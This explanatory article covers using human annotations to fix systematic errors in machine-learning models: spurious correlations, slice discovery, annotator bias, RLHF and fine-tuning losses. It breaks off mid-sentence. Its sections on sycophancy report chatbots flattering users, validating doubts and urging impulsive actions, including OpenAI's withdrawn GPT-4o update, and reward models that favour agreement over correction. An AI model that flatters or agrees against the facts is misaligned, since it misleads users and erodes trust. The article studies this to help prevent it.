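# Using human annotations to correct systematic errors in trained machine-learning models

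## What systematic errors are and the two ways to correct them

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights from examples. For each example, a program compares the model's output with a person's answer, then changes the weights slightly to move the output towards that answer. Sentiment classifiers, which sort reviews into positive and negative, are trained this way, and so are classifiers of chest X-rays.

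Systematic errors are mistakes that a trained model repeats on a certain kind of input. A person who looks at a few of them can often tell what is going wrong, and can then provide annotations, such as the right label, a mark on a cue the model should ignore, or a written rule. Developers can train the model further on these annotations, or they can use them to change how much different parts of the model count towards its answer while leaving what it has learned unchanged.

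### Systematic and random errors

A systematic error is a mistake a model makes repeatedly on inputs that share a describable property. *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2022), a paper on corrections written in plain English, uses the example "The tacos were the bomb", which is praise. If a classifier of restaurant reviews labels this sentence negative, and does the same with "the ribs are bomb" and every other review that uses "bomb" this way, it is making a systematic error. The classifier might also get one review wrong because the writer misspelled "delicious", and another because the sentence is so garbled that two human readers would disagree about it. Those two failures are not a systematic error because they have nothing in common.

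*Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026), a guide to building language-processing systems, calls failures of that second sort random. It concludes that one fix resolves many systematic failures because they share a cause, while random errors each need their own special case, and the special cases pile up until they cause mistakes elsewhere.

A language model's errors can also be random in the sense that the same question can get different answers on different runs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) handle this by majority voting, asking the model each question many times and keeping the most common answer. Errors that vary from run to run mostly cancel out, leaving those the model makes on that input most of the time. In one of their examples, a small language model calculates two sevenths of 84 as 12, when it is 24. An error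 is systematic only if other inputs fail for the same reason. Repetition on a single input is not enough, because an ordinary classifier will give the same wrong answer to the same misspelling every time.

A slice is the set of inputs that share such a property, like reviews containing slang or X-rays from one particular hospital. *Domino* (2022) presents a tool for finding slices and requires each slice to be coherent, meaning that its members share a concept people can understand. The requirement matters because collecting misclassified inputs at random easily produces a set with a very high error rate. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) points out that such a set is unlikely to be coherent, and an annotator could do little with it.

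### Why ordinary training leaves systematic errors in place

The standard training procedure, empirical risk minimisation, looks for the weights $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is its correct label, and the loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the label. Each of the $n$ examples has weight $1/n$, so a slice's total weight is proportional to its size. If one review in five hundred uses slang, a classifier can get all the slang reviews wrong and still reach 99.8 per cent accuracy.

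Large networks, however, have enough weights to memorise the few slang reviews in the training set, after which those reviews contribute almost nothing to the loss. Further training then does little to teach the model the general pattern, so it can still misclassify reviews that contain new slang. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, attribute the problem to this failure to generalise from training examples to new ones.

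The training data can also contain a spurious correlation, which is a link between an input property and the label that holds in that data but not in the task. Sagawa and colleagues give the example of deciding whether one sentence contradicts another. In a widely used dataset for this task, crowd workers tended to use words such as "never" and "nobody" when they wrote the contradicting sentences. A model that treats "never" as a sign of contradiction will therefore do well on average but badly on sentences that agree with each other and contain the word. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a pneumonia detector that relied on markers that differed from hospital to hospital. Pneumonia was more common in some hospitals than in others, so the markers predicted the label even though they had nothing to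 do with lungs.

Testing often fails to expose this because developers usually measure accuracy on examples held back from training, which come from the same source and carry the same correlation. Different research communities have studied the problem under names such as "shortcut learning" and "the Clever Hans effect", the latter after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums.

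In a third case, called underspecification, the training labels fit several rules equally well, but the rules give different answers on other inputs. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of a training set in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A rule based on the animal and a rule based on the ground both classify every image correctly. Choosing between them requires more information, such as the label of one cow in a desert.

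Underspecification and spurious correlation overlap (the grass is an example of both), but *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives a good reason to distinguish them. Sometimes a bad cue does improve the average score. Doctors draw in surgical ink around skin lesions that worry them, and the ink may record a judgement based on information missing from the photograph. A classifier that ignores the ink will score worse on such photographs, and two classifiers trained in the same way should both learn to depend on it. In an underspecified problem, a sound rule scores just as well as an unsound one, and which one the model learns can depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers that start the training. Correcting a model that relies on the ink therefore lowers its accuracy somewhat on data like the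 training data, whereas training a model to use the cow instead of the grass need not.

### Groups and worst-group accuracy

Since an average can hide a failing slice, researchers who study spurious correlations report a second number. They divide the data into groups, where a group is the set of examples that share both a label and a value of the spurious property. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst:

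$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g}\ \frac{\text{correct predictions in group } g}{\text{examples in group } g}$$

A classifier that scores 99, 97, 90 and 55 per cent on four groups has a worst-group accuracy of 55 per cent, however large the other three groups are.

The usual example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues made by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. The label is the type of bird, waterbird or landbird, and the spurious property is the background, so there are four groups. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so a model that got all 56 wrong would lose just over one percentage point of average training accuracy.

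The same approach works outside image classification. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) applies it to AI agents that choose between a web search and a code interpreter. In training, the factual questions have a formatting cue that the mathematical ones lack. The error to look for is an agent searching the web for the answer to a calculation because the question contains that cue.

A group is narrower than a slice. For example, "reviews containing slang" is a slice, while "positive reviews containing slang" can be a group. Computing worst-group accuracy also takes annotation work, because someone must first name the suspect property and record its value for every test example.

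### The parts a correction can act on

A neural network works in layers, each of which transforms the numbers it receives from the layer before. The numbers that come out of the later layers are features. In a bird classifier one feature might be high when the image contains a webbed foot, and another when it contains rippling water. The final layer turns features into a decision. For each possible label $y$ it multiplies every feature $h_j(x)$ by a weight and adds up the results:

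$$s_y(x) = \sum_j w_{yj}\, h_j(x) + b_y$$

The constant $b_y$ is an offset, and the network predicts the label with the highest score. A network with a good webbed-foot feature can therefore still classify a duck on a lawn as a landbird if the weights on the background features are large enough to override that feature.

A prediction head is the part of a network that turns features into an output. In a simple classifier, it is the final layer. Designers can attach several heads to one shared body. If these heads were trained on the cows and camels, one might depend on the animal and another on the ground.

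An expert is usually a larger part, a sub-network that handles certain kinds of input better than others. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) defines a mixture of experts as a model that merges the outputs of several such networks, with weights that depend on the input and are assigned by a function called a gate. Some gates give every expert some weight. Others, which *Mixture-of-Experts for Time Series Analysis* (2026) describes as sparse, run only the few experts with the highest scores to save computation.

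Features, heads and experts are components, which are parts of a model whose influence a person or a program can change separately. Concepts and correction modules are also components. Concepts are values with human names, such as "wing colour", that some models compute in an intermediate layer before they reach a decision. A correction module is a small extra network that developers add to a finished model to adjust its output.

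### Retraining and recombination

Retraining changes a model's weights by further training on annotated data, usually through fine-tuning, which starts from the existing weights instead of from scratch. To fix the taco error, a developer would gather reviews that use "bomb" as slang, have people label them, and continue training. The main advantage of retraining is that it can add something the model lacked. But people must supply enough examples, with enough variety, to convey the pattern. Murty and colleagues explain that if nearly all the added reviews use "bomb" as praise, the model can learn the rule "bomb is always positive," which replaces one systematic error with another. Retraining can also cause forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before. The work also has to be repeated. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) notes that fine-tuning a robot requires new data and a new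 deployment for every change in conditions.

Recombination leaves the learned parts as they are and changes how much each counts, or when it applies. Its simplest form is a weighted sum. If a network has $K$ heads with outputs $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, the combined output is

$$f_w(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k f_k(x)$$

and the annotations set only the weights $w_k$, as Lee, Williams and colleagues do in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024). With so few numbers to choose, a handful of labels may be enough. The method has a hard limit, however. If no head has picked up the slang sense of "bomb", no choice of weights will produce it.

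Recombination can also be too broad. Turning down a feature affects every input, including those where the feature helps, so many methods add a gate that limits the correction to the inputs that need it. Recombination still requires some initial training, because the heads must be trained to differ from one another before they can be reweighted. After that, it avoids the training that each new correction would otherwise require.

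Freezing a model, which means keeping its weights fixed, does not guarantee that a correction will leave its good outputs unchanged. Kishore (2026) argues in *Safe Error Correction for Language Models* that with the base model frozen, "there is nothing to forget", but this is true only of the weights. Kishore's correction module adjusts the language model's scores on every input, whether or not the original answer was wrong. Its training also includes a penalty for straying from the original model's outputs, which would be unnecessary if freezing the weights were enough to prevent side effects.

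Several methods fall between the two approaches. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) proposes refitting only the final layer. This is technically retraining because it changes weights, but it can only change how much existing features count. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021), a survey of human feedback on text classifiers, describes another hybrid, in which people disable features they judge irrelevant and the developers then retrain the model on the rest. For such methods, knowing which weights are allowed to change matters more than deciding which approach they belong to.

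### What people can supply

Labels are only one kind of annotation. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni catalogue the forms that feedback on text classifiers takes, and Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, do something similar for systems that learn to act. Between them, and with the concepts and rules already mentioned, the main kinds are these:

- A label gives the right answer for one input. An annotator marks "The tacos were the bomb" as positive.
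- A rating scores one output, for instance a simulated robot's walk on a scale from 1 to 10.
- A preference says which of two outputs is better, as when a reader picks the more helpful of two chatbot replies.
- A marked reason shows which parts of an input should or should not matter. Someone checking a topic classifier strikes out a punctuation mark that it had relied on.
- A judgement on a feature applies to a part of the model itself. A moderator who finds that an abuse detector has a feature for women's names switches that feature off.
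- A corrected concept replaces an intermediate value, such as "black" with "brown" for the colour of a bird's wing.
- A written rule states a condition and a consequence: "If food is described as bomb, then food is good", in the wording of Murty and colleagues.
- A demonstration shows the whole task done well. An operator steers a robot arm through picking up a cup.
- A correction of behaviour starts from a flawed attempt and improves it, as when someone pushes the arm into the right position halfway through.

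The same kind of annotation can be used in either approach. For example, five labels can be added to a fine-tuning set or used to decide which head to trust. Kinds of annotation differ in how many inputs they cover. A label applies to a single input, while a rule applies to every input that meets its condition, but only a person who has already worked out what is wrong can write the rule. A comparison of five rules with a hundred labels should therefore account for the hours and expertise each set required.

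### What the evidence has to settle

The first practical question about any method is how many annotations, and what kind, it needs to correct the error. A fix that needs ten thousand expert labels may be impractical for a hospital that sees the relevant condition twice a month.

A fix should also work on new cases. A classifier that gets the annotated taco review right may have learned only that sentence. It should be able to handle "the ribs are bomb" as well, but whether it should handle "dope" depends on what the annotator meant to teach it.

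The correction should also avoid introducing new errors. A corrected model should classify "The chef bombed" as a complaint, and it should not classify a report that the police found a bomb in the restaurant as praise. It should also still correctly classify the thousands of ordinary reviews that it got right before the correction.

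## Finding a systematic error and collecting usable annotations

To correct a systematic error, someone first has to work out what the failing inputs have in common. Usually, a person reads a sample of the model's errors and proposes a property that many of them share, such as slang. Annotators or a program then label a fresh set of inputs for that property, including inputs the model gets right. Finally, the developer compares the model's error rate on inputs with the property to its error rate on inputs without it.

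Testing whether a property is linked to a model's errors requires correct predictions as well as errors, because a property can be common among errors simply by being common everywhere. If 40 per cent of all reviews mention the service, finding the same rate among misclassified reviews is little evidence of a link. The test also requires new data, because the person chose the property to fit the errors in the original sample.

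### Checking a suspected pattern

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, gave a language model 160 questions that each asked for a renewal code in a document of linked tables. The model answered 102 correctly. Its error rate was 7.5 per cent on questions that took one lookup to get from a project to its code, and 65 per cent on those that took three. One possible reason is that the model stopped partway, since several of its wrong answers were codes from an intermediate table.

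A gap that large is hard to attribute to chance, but a developer who tries forty properties on a small dataset will usually find a few sizeable gaps by chance. Repantis and colleagues propose a two-stage procedure, JANUS, to deal with this. The developer fixes a list of yes-or-no properties before looking at the errors, then splits the examples into two parts. On one part, a program calculates the gap in error rates for each property, then shuffles the yes and no labels among the examples and calculates the gap again. A shuffled property has no connection to the errors, so its gap shows what chance alone can produce.

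With $L$ real properties and $K$ shuffled ones, the estimated share of false findings at a threshold $\tau$ is

$$\frac{(L/K)\,D(\tau)}{R(\tau)}$$

where $R(\tau)$ and $D(\tau)$ are the numbers of real and shuffled properties whose gap is at least $\tau$. The audit of the table questions used 10 properties and 200 shuffled ones. If 10 of the 200 passed some threshold, about half a real property should pass by luck, and if six real ones passed, the estimate would be 0.5/6, or about 8 per cent. JANUS picks the lowest threshold that keeps the estimate at or below 10 per cent. It then reports a property only if the gap on the held-out part runs in the same direction and is at least ten percentage points.

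Six properties passed, but five of them were versions of "needs many lookups", so a developer should count those five as one problem. JANUS confirmed no properties on samples from two public benchmarks. This is weak evidence about the model, because with samples this small the procedure would confirm a real 15-point gap less than a tenth of the time. The fixed list and the held-out check are worth copying, but the shuffled properties may not be essential. A standard statistical test, corrected for multiple comparisons, picked out the same six properties and produced fewer false positives in simulations that contained no real pattern.

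### Automatic slice discovery

All of this assumes that somebody has thought of the right property. Wu's 2022 doctoral thesis, *Interactive AI Model Debugging and Correction*, describes tools that help experts find it by grouping similar examples and testing what the model would do if an input were slightly different. Slice discovery algorithms are meant to automate more of the search. According to *BehaviorBox* (2025), early ones relied on metadata, meaning facts recorded about each input, such as which hospital took an X-ray, so they could not find a slice defined by a property that nobody had recorded.

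Later algorithms do not need metadata. They convert each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images, and look for clusters where the model makes many errors. Domino and PlaneSpot both work this way but use different embeddings and clustering methods. A person then looks at each cluster and describes what its images have in common.

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* tested whether those descriptions are right. Fifteen computer science students with some machine-learning experience looked at clusters of photographs in which a model was supposed to detect objects such as trains, giraffes and broccoli. For each cluster, they described where they thought the model did badly. The researchers gathered new photographs that matched each description and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below its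 accuracy on the object in general. They found enough matching photographs to test 136 of the 180 descriptions.

Participants' testable descriptions were correct 35 per cent of the time when they saw a random selection of errors, 49 per cent with PlaneSpot and 73 per cent with Domino. Only Domino's advantage over the random selection was statistically significant. Even with Domino, a developer following these descriptions would have collected the wrong data about a quarter of the time.

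Participants also could not tell whether a description was correct by how well it fitted the photographs. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs on display matched a description, it was correct 60 per cent of the time, about the same as for the two algorithms' clusters overall. The researchers suggest this is because an algorithm that looks for errors may select the few failures from a group the model usually handles well. A cluster of misclassified snowy stop signs can look convincing even if the model recognises most snowy stop signs. Participants also interpreted the same cluster differently. All three people who saw a cluster gave equivalent descriptions only 25 per cent of the time, and all three gave different descriptions 30 per cent of the time.

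A newer tool, *CB-SLICE* (2026), looks for slices using concepts that a model has learned to predict, such as wing colour. It separates slices where the model gets a concept wrong from slices where it gets every concept right but the combination is rare. Correcting a concept can help only in the first case. The method requires a concept-based model to be trained and a good set of concepts to start from.

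### Searching along predefined dimensions

Another way to avoid clusters that nobody can describe is to choose the descriptions first. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of properties that safety experts care about. For pedestrian detection, these include age, clothing colour and whether something blocks the view. CLIP, a model that scores how well text fits an image, labels every photograph for each property. A search program called SliceLine then groups the photographs by one or two properties at a time and ranks these groups, called slices, by error rate and size. Every slice therefore has a description, but the method cannot find a weakness that involves a property missing from the list.

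The difficulty is that CLIP makes mistakes. Suppose a detector misses 30 per cent of pedestrians in dark clothing and 5 per cent of the others, and that 80 per cent of the photographs labelled "dark clothing" really belong there. If the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the detector's mistakes, the measured error rate in the slice is

$$0.8 \times 30\% + 0.2 \times 5\% = 25\%$$

The wrongly included photographs dilute the slice and make the weakness look milder than it is. To undo this, Gannamaneni and colleagues also use the error rate among photographs labelled as outside the slice. Let $m_{\text{in}}$ and $m_{\text{out}}$ be the two measured error rates, $q_{\text{in}}$ the share of "inside" labels that are right, and $q_{\text{out}}$ the share of "outside" labels that are right. The true error rate inside the slice is then

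$$e_{\text{in}} = \frac{q_{\text{out}}\, m_{\text{in}} - (1 - q_{\text{in}})\, m_{\text{out}}}{q_{\text{in}} + q_{\text{out}} - 1}$$

If 95 per cent of the "outside" labels are right, the measured error rate outside is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 30% = 6.25%. The formula then gives (0.95 × 25% − 0.2 × 6.25%) / 0.75 = 30%, the correct value.

The calculation fails if the same photographs are hard for both CLIP and the detector. At night, for example, CLIP may miss dark clothing and the detector may miss the person wearing it. The table gives an example with 500 photographs, 100 of which actually show dark clothing. In both columns, the detector misses 30 of those 100 pedestrians. In the right-hand column, it misses half of those whose clothing CLIP mislabeled.

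| Photographs | Number | Detector errors if unrelated to labelling mistakes | Detector errors if related |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark clothing, labelled dark | 80 | 24 | 20 |
| Other clothing, labelled dark | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Dark clothing, labelled other | 20 | 6 | 10 |
| Other clothing, labelled other | 380 | 19 | 19 |
| Measured error rate, labelled dark | 100 | 25% | 21% |
| Measured error rate, labelled other | 400 | 6.25% | 7.25% |
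| Corrected estimate for dark clothing | | 30% | 24.7% |

When CLIP's mistakes are related to the detector's, the correction recovers only part of the missing error. Related mistakes can also lead to an overestimate. If CLIP labels any dim photograph "dark clothing" and the detector struggles in dim light, clothing will look like the problem when lighting is the cause.

The full formula has extra terms for this, but to use them a developer must know how the detector's error rate differs between correctly and incorrectly labelled photographs, which takes a lot of human checking. Gannamaneni and colleagues therefore leave the terms out, although their own experiments show that the two kinds of mistake are sometimes related. Their version needs only the shares of correct labels, which they estimate for driving and railway images by having people check 60 images per property. Those shares ranged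 from 42 to 99 per cent. If the shares for "inside" and "outside" add up to about 100 per cent, the denominator is close to zero and the labels carry almost no information, so the method discards the slice.

The effect of this correction is easiest to see on CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs that comes with its own property labels. The classifier had to recognise each image as a person, and it often failed when people wore hats. For women in hats, the measured error rate was 38 per cent, the corrected rate 61 and the true rate 69. For people in hats without beards, the figures were 33, 69 and 51, so the measured rate was 18 points too low and the corrected one 18 points too high. Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that overestimating a weakness is safer than underestimating it. That is reasonable in a safety audit, but a developer with a limited annotation budget could spend it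 on the wrong slice, so it would help to check a top-ranked slice by hand first.

### Choosing which examples to label

Once a developer suspects a slice, people have to label examples from it, and they can rarely label them all. A random sample is the simplest choice and the only usual option that gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate without further adjustment. But random sampling is inefficient for rare slices. If one review in 500 uses slang, an annotator would have to read about 5,000 reviews to find ten that do.

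Uncertainty sampling picks the inputs on which a model is least sure, such as those where its two highest-scoring labels are almost tied. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, used it to find members of a slice. They trained a small classifier to predict whether an online comment belonged to a given slice, got true labels for the comments it was least sure about, and retrained it. On one slice, the classifier reached 85.8 per cent accuracy with 250 of a possible 12,504 labels, and uncertainty sampling did better than random selection or methods that choose varied comments. Slices about identity, such as comments that mention women or Christians, needed only a few hundred labels, but the classifier barely improved with under 1,000 on slices defined by readers' reactions, such as "sad", probably because those comments share few words.

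The uncertainty in that experiment was about slice membership. Using the faulty model's own uncertainty is riskier, because models often make systematic errors with high confidence. A sentiment classifier that has learned that "bomb" is negative may give "The tacos were the bomb" a 98 per cent chance of being a complaint, so uncertainty sampling would not select it for annotation.

Disagreement between models can catch some of these cases. A developer trains several models and asks people to label the inputs on which they differ. Two classifiers trained on the cows and camels might differ on a cow in a desert, and one label would show which to trust. This works only if the models have learned different rules. If all of them have learned that "bomb" is negative, they will agree on the wrong label for the tacos. It therefore makes sense to use uncertainty or disagreement to find examples for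 the correction, and to measure error rates on a separate random sample.

### Random mistakes by annotators

Annotators also make mistakes. If their mistakes are independent, developers can reduce errors by asking several people and taking the majority answer. If three annotators are each wrong 10 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority will be wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. But using three annotators triples the cost, so developers often look for the labels that most need a second opinion.

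Guo (2021), in *Learning From How Humans Correct*, trained a commercial text classifier on most of a set of 2.04 million labelled examples. Guo then found 300,000 examples where the model's prediction differed from the human label, and had people label them again. A model trained on the revised labels scored 91.7 per cent on the test set, up from 83.3. Some of that gain may be an artefact, because the test set was also relabelled and the annotators could see the model's predictions. But in a separate human evaluation of 5,000 randomly chosen texts, accuracy rose from 88.0 to 97.2 per cent, which suggests that much of the improvement was real.

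Correcting some bad labels can also make it easier to find others. *ActiveAED* (Weber and Plank, 2023) ranks examples by how strongly a model favours another label over the one given, averaged over training. Correctly labelled examples tend to score low because the model learns them early. After a person checks the 50 most suspicious examples, the method retrains the model on the corrected data and ranks the examples again. It found errors more accurately than existing methods on seven of eight datasets, improving average precision by up to six percentage points. These tests simulated a person who always gave the right answer, so the gains might be smaller with real annotators.

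If nobody is available to relabel doubtful examples, a developer can drop them. In *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*, Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2025) train a model on noisy labels, keep only the examples where its prediction matches the label, and train again. This raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points on an image dataset whose labels they had randomised to protect privacy. Their mathematical analysis covers a related method, retraining on all of the model's predictions, and assumes that each label is flipped independently at random. When the error is systematic, agreement between model and label is much weaker evidence that the label is correct. If the annotators also thought "the bomb" was an insult, the model would learn this from them, its prediction would match their label, and neither Guo's method nor this one would flag the example.

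### Biases that annotators share

Majority voting fails for the same reason. If all three annotators prefer the longer of two answers regardless of content, the majority vote will go to the longer answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions could bias a whole group of annotators in the same direction. Quality checks based on agreement would not remove this bias and could even make the biased annotations look reliable.

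Shared bias is a particular concern for chatbots because of how companies train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which they will prefer, and further training pushes the chatbot towards responses that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, warns that annotators can be swayed by a response's opening words, length and formatting.

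Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for such tendencies in 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training set. When only one of two responses was laid out as a list, annotators chose it 65.5 per cent of the time. The equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4 per cent. The researchers then made pairs of responses that differed mainly in one such feature, and found that preference models' choices conflicted with the majority view of three people in 39.4 per cent of cases. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time, so training may have turned a slight bias in the data into a much stronger one in the model.

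For lists, however, the reward models' preferences mostly matched people's. People may simply like lists, in which case the developer has to decide whether that counts as a bias. Removing a preference can also do harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that annotators favour longer responses, but it also cites an experiment in which balancing the data for length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts that needed a long answer.

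The evidence that people prefer sycophantic responses, which agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, is mixed. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses 9 per cent higher in quality and trusted the model more. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), an objective chatbot got a mean respect rating of 3.66, against 4.47 for a strongly sycophantic one. But *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found that ratings improved from critical to neutral or affirming responses, then fell once the responses became sycophantic. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, people chose the sycophantic version only about half the time. People may dislike being contradicted more than they enjoy being flattered, which would fit most of these results. If so, training a model on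 their ratings could still teach it not to correct users.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how training can turn a modest bias into a large one. A common model of preferences sets the probability that people prefer response $y$ to response $y'$ at

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

where $r$ is the reward. Suppose annotators choose an agreeing response over a correcting one 60 per cent of the time. The reward for agreeing is then higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In the idealised form of RLHF that they analyse, training multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales, where $\beta$ measures how hard the training pushes. A chatbot that initially agrees with a false belief half the time will have odds of $1.5^{\beta}$ to 1 of agreeing afterwards. At $\beta = 5$ it agrees 88 per cent of the time,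 although the annotators preferred agreement only 60 per cent of the time.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often real reward models favour sycophantic responses. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of many responses made sycophancy more common on those prompts and rarer on the rest. They also conjecture, without testing it, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as with a chatbot's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, since people may favour responses that match their own beliefs.

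### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

OpenAI used data from those buttons in an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. Users soon found the model excessively agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

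In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its later account is more careful about the cause. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including new ways of using memory, fresher data, and an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the effects, so user feedback is best regarded as a likely contributor.

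The tests before release had a related weakness, because their measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, and the results were good. If users reward agreement, such a test will favour a sycophantic model for the same reason that the training did. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy and went ahead because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision, and said that it would add sycophancy tests and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user ratings are good.

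Developers can also look for such biases before training begins. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a tool that groups preference data by topic and measures which response features the labels reward in each group. It keeps only the effects that have the same direction in both halves of the data. A person can then judge whether the labels reward agreement, for example, only where it makes sense or across the whole dataset.

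## Retraining on corrected examples

Fine-tuning is the standard way to correct a model, and researchers often use it as the baseline when they test written patches, reweighted prediction heads or ways of steering robots. It can also break answers the model already gets right, because those answers depend on the same weights.

### The procedure

A developer who has gathered labelled slang reviews to fix the taco error should set some aside for testing. If the model writes text instead of choosing a label, annotators can write the correct answer or pick the better of two answers to form a preference pair.

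The developer then mixes these examples with ordinary training data, so that the loss still depends on how well the model handles everything else. The mix should also include reviews where "bomb" is negative, to prevent the opposite error. The developer trains from the current weights in small steps, saving copies of the model, called checkpoints, and testing each one on the held-out slang reviews and a sample of ordinary ones. The last checkpoint is often not the best, because a model trained for long on a few examples tends to memorise them.

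### Losses for answers and for preferences

When annotators supply correct answers, training makes those answers more probable. A language model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For an input $x$ and a correct answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the supervised loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

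where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. A classifier's label works like an answer with a single token. If the classifier gives "positive" a 2 per cent chance for the taco review, the loss is 3.9. At 90 per cent, the loss is only 0.1, so the example has little further influence.

This loss contains no information about which wrong answer to avoid. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses preference pairs to supply it, and does so without the separate reward model that RLHF needs. If $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one, the loss is

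$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, and $\beta$ is a constant. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 3. The bracket is then 5, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to 0.47.

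The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so training can reduce it by making both less likely, provided that the rejected one falls further. The probability then goes to some third answer that no annotator has seen. Developers often run supervised training first for this reason. Kishore does this, then uses a version of DPO that leaves out $p_{\text{ref}}$. In that version, the loss is largest on pairs where the model strongly prefers the wrong answer, so those pairs change the weights most.

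### The KL penalty

A developer can also penalise the new model for departing from the old one. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to each possible output:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{y} p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

The sum is zero if the new model gives the same probabilities as the old one. If the old model gave a review a 90 per cent chance of being positive and the new one gives it 50 per cent, the sum is 0.37. The constant $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between correcting errors and staying close to the old model's predictions.

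The penalty's effect also depends on which examples it is computed on. Malon, Li and Kruus (2022), in *Fast Few-shot Debugging for NLU Test Suites*, computed it on random examples from the original training data, where the old model's behaviour is mostly worth keeping. Kishore computed it on the correction examples, many of which the old model got wrong, so the penalty partly works against the fix.

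### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so the training program has to store a gradient and other running values for each one, as well as the weight itself. For a model with 120 billion weights, this takes a great deal of memory.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains far fewer numbers. It freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

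$$W' = W + sBA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, $B$ has 4,096 rows and 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 per cent as many. The scale $s$ is fixed. $B$ starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins. After training, the developer can keep the added matrices separate or merge them into $W$.

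Low rank limits the kinds of change that training can make to each layer. It does not limit how much the model's answers change.

### Forgetting

A small training step on a corrected example $a$ also changes the loss on every other example $b$, by approximately

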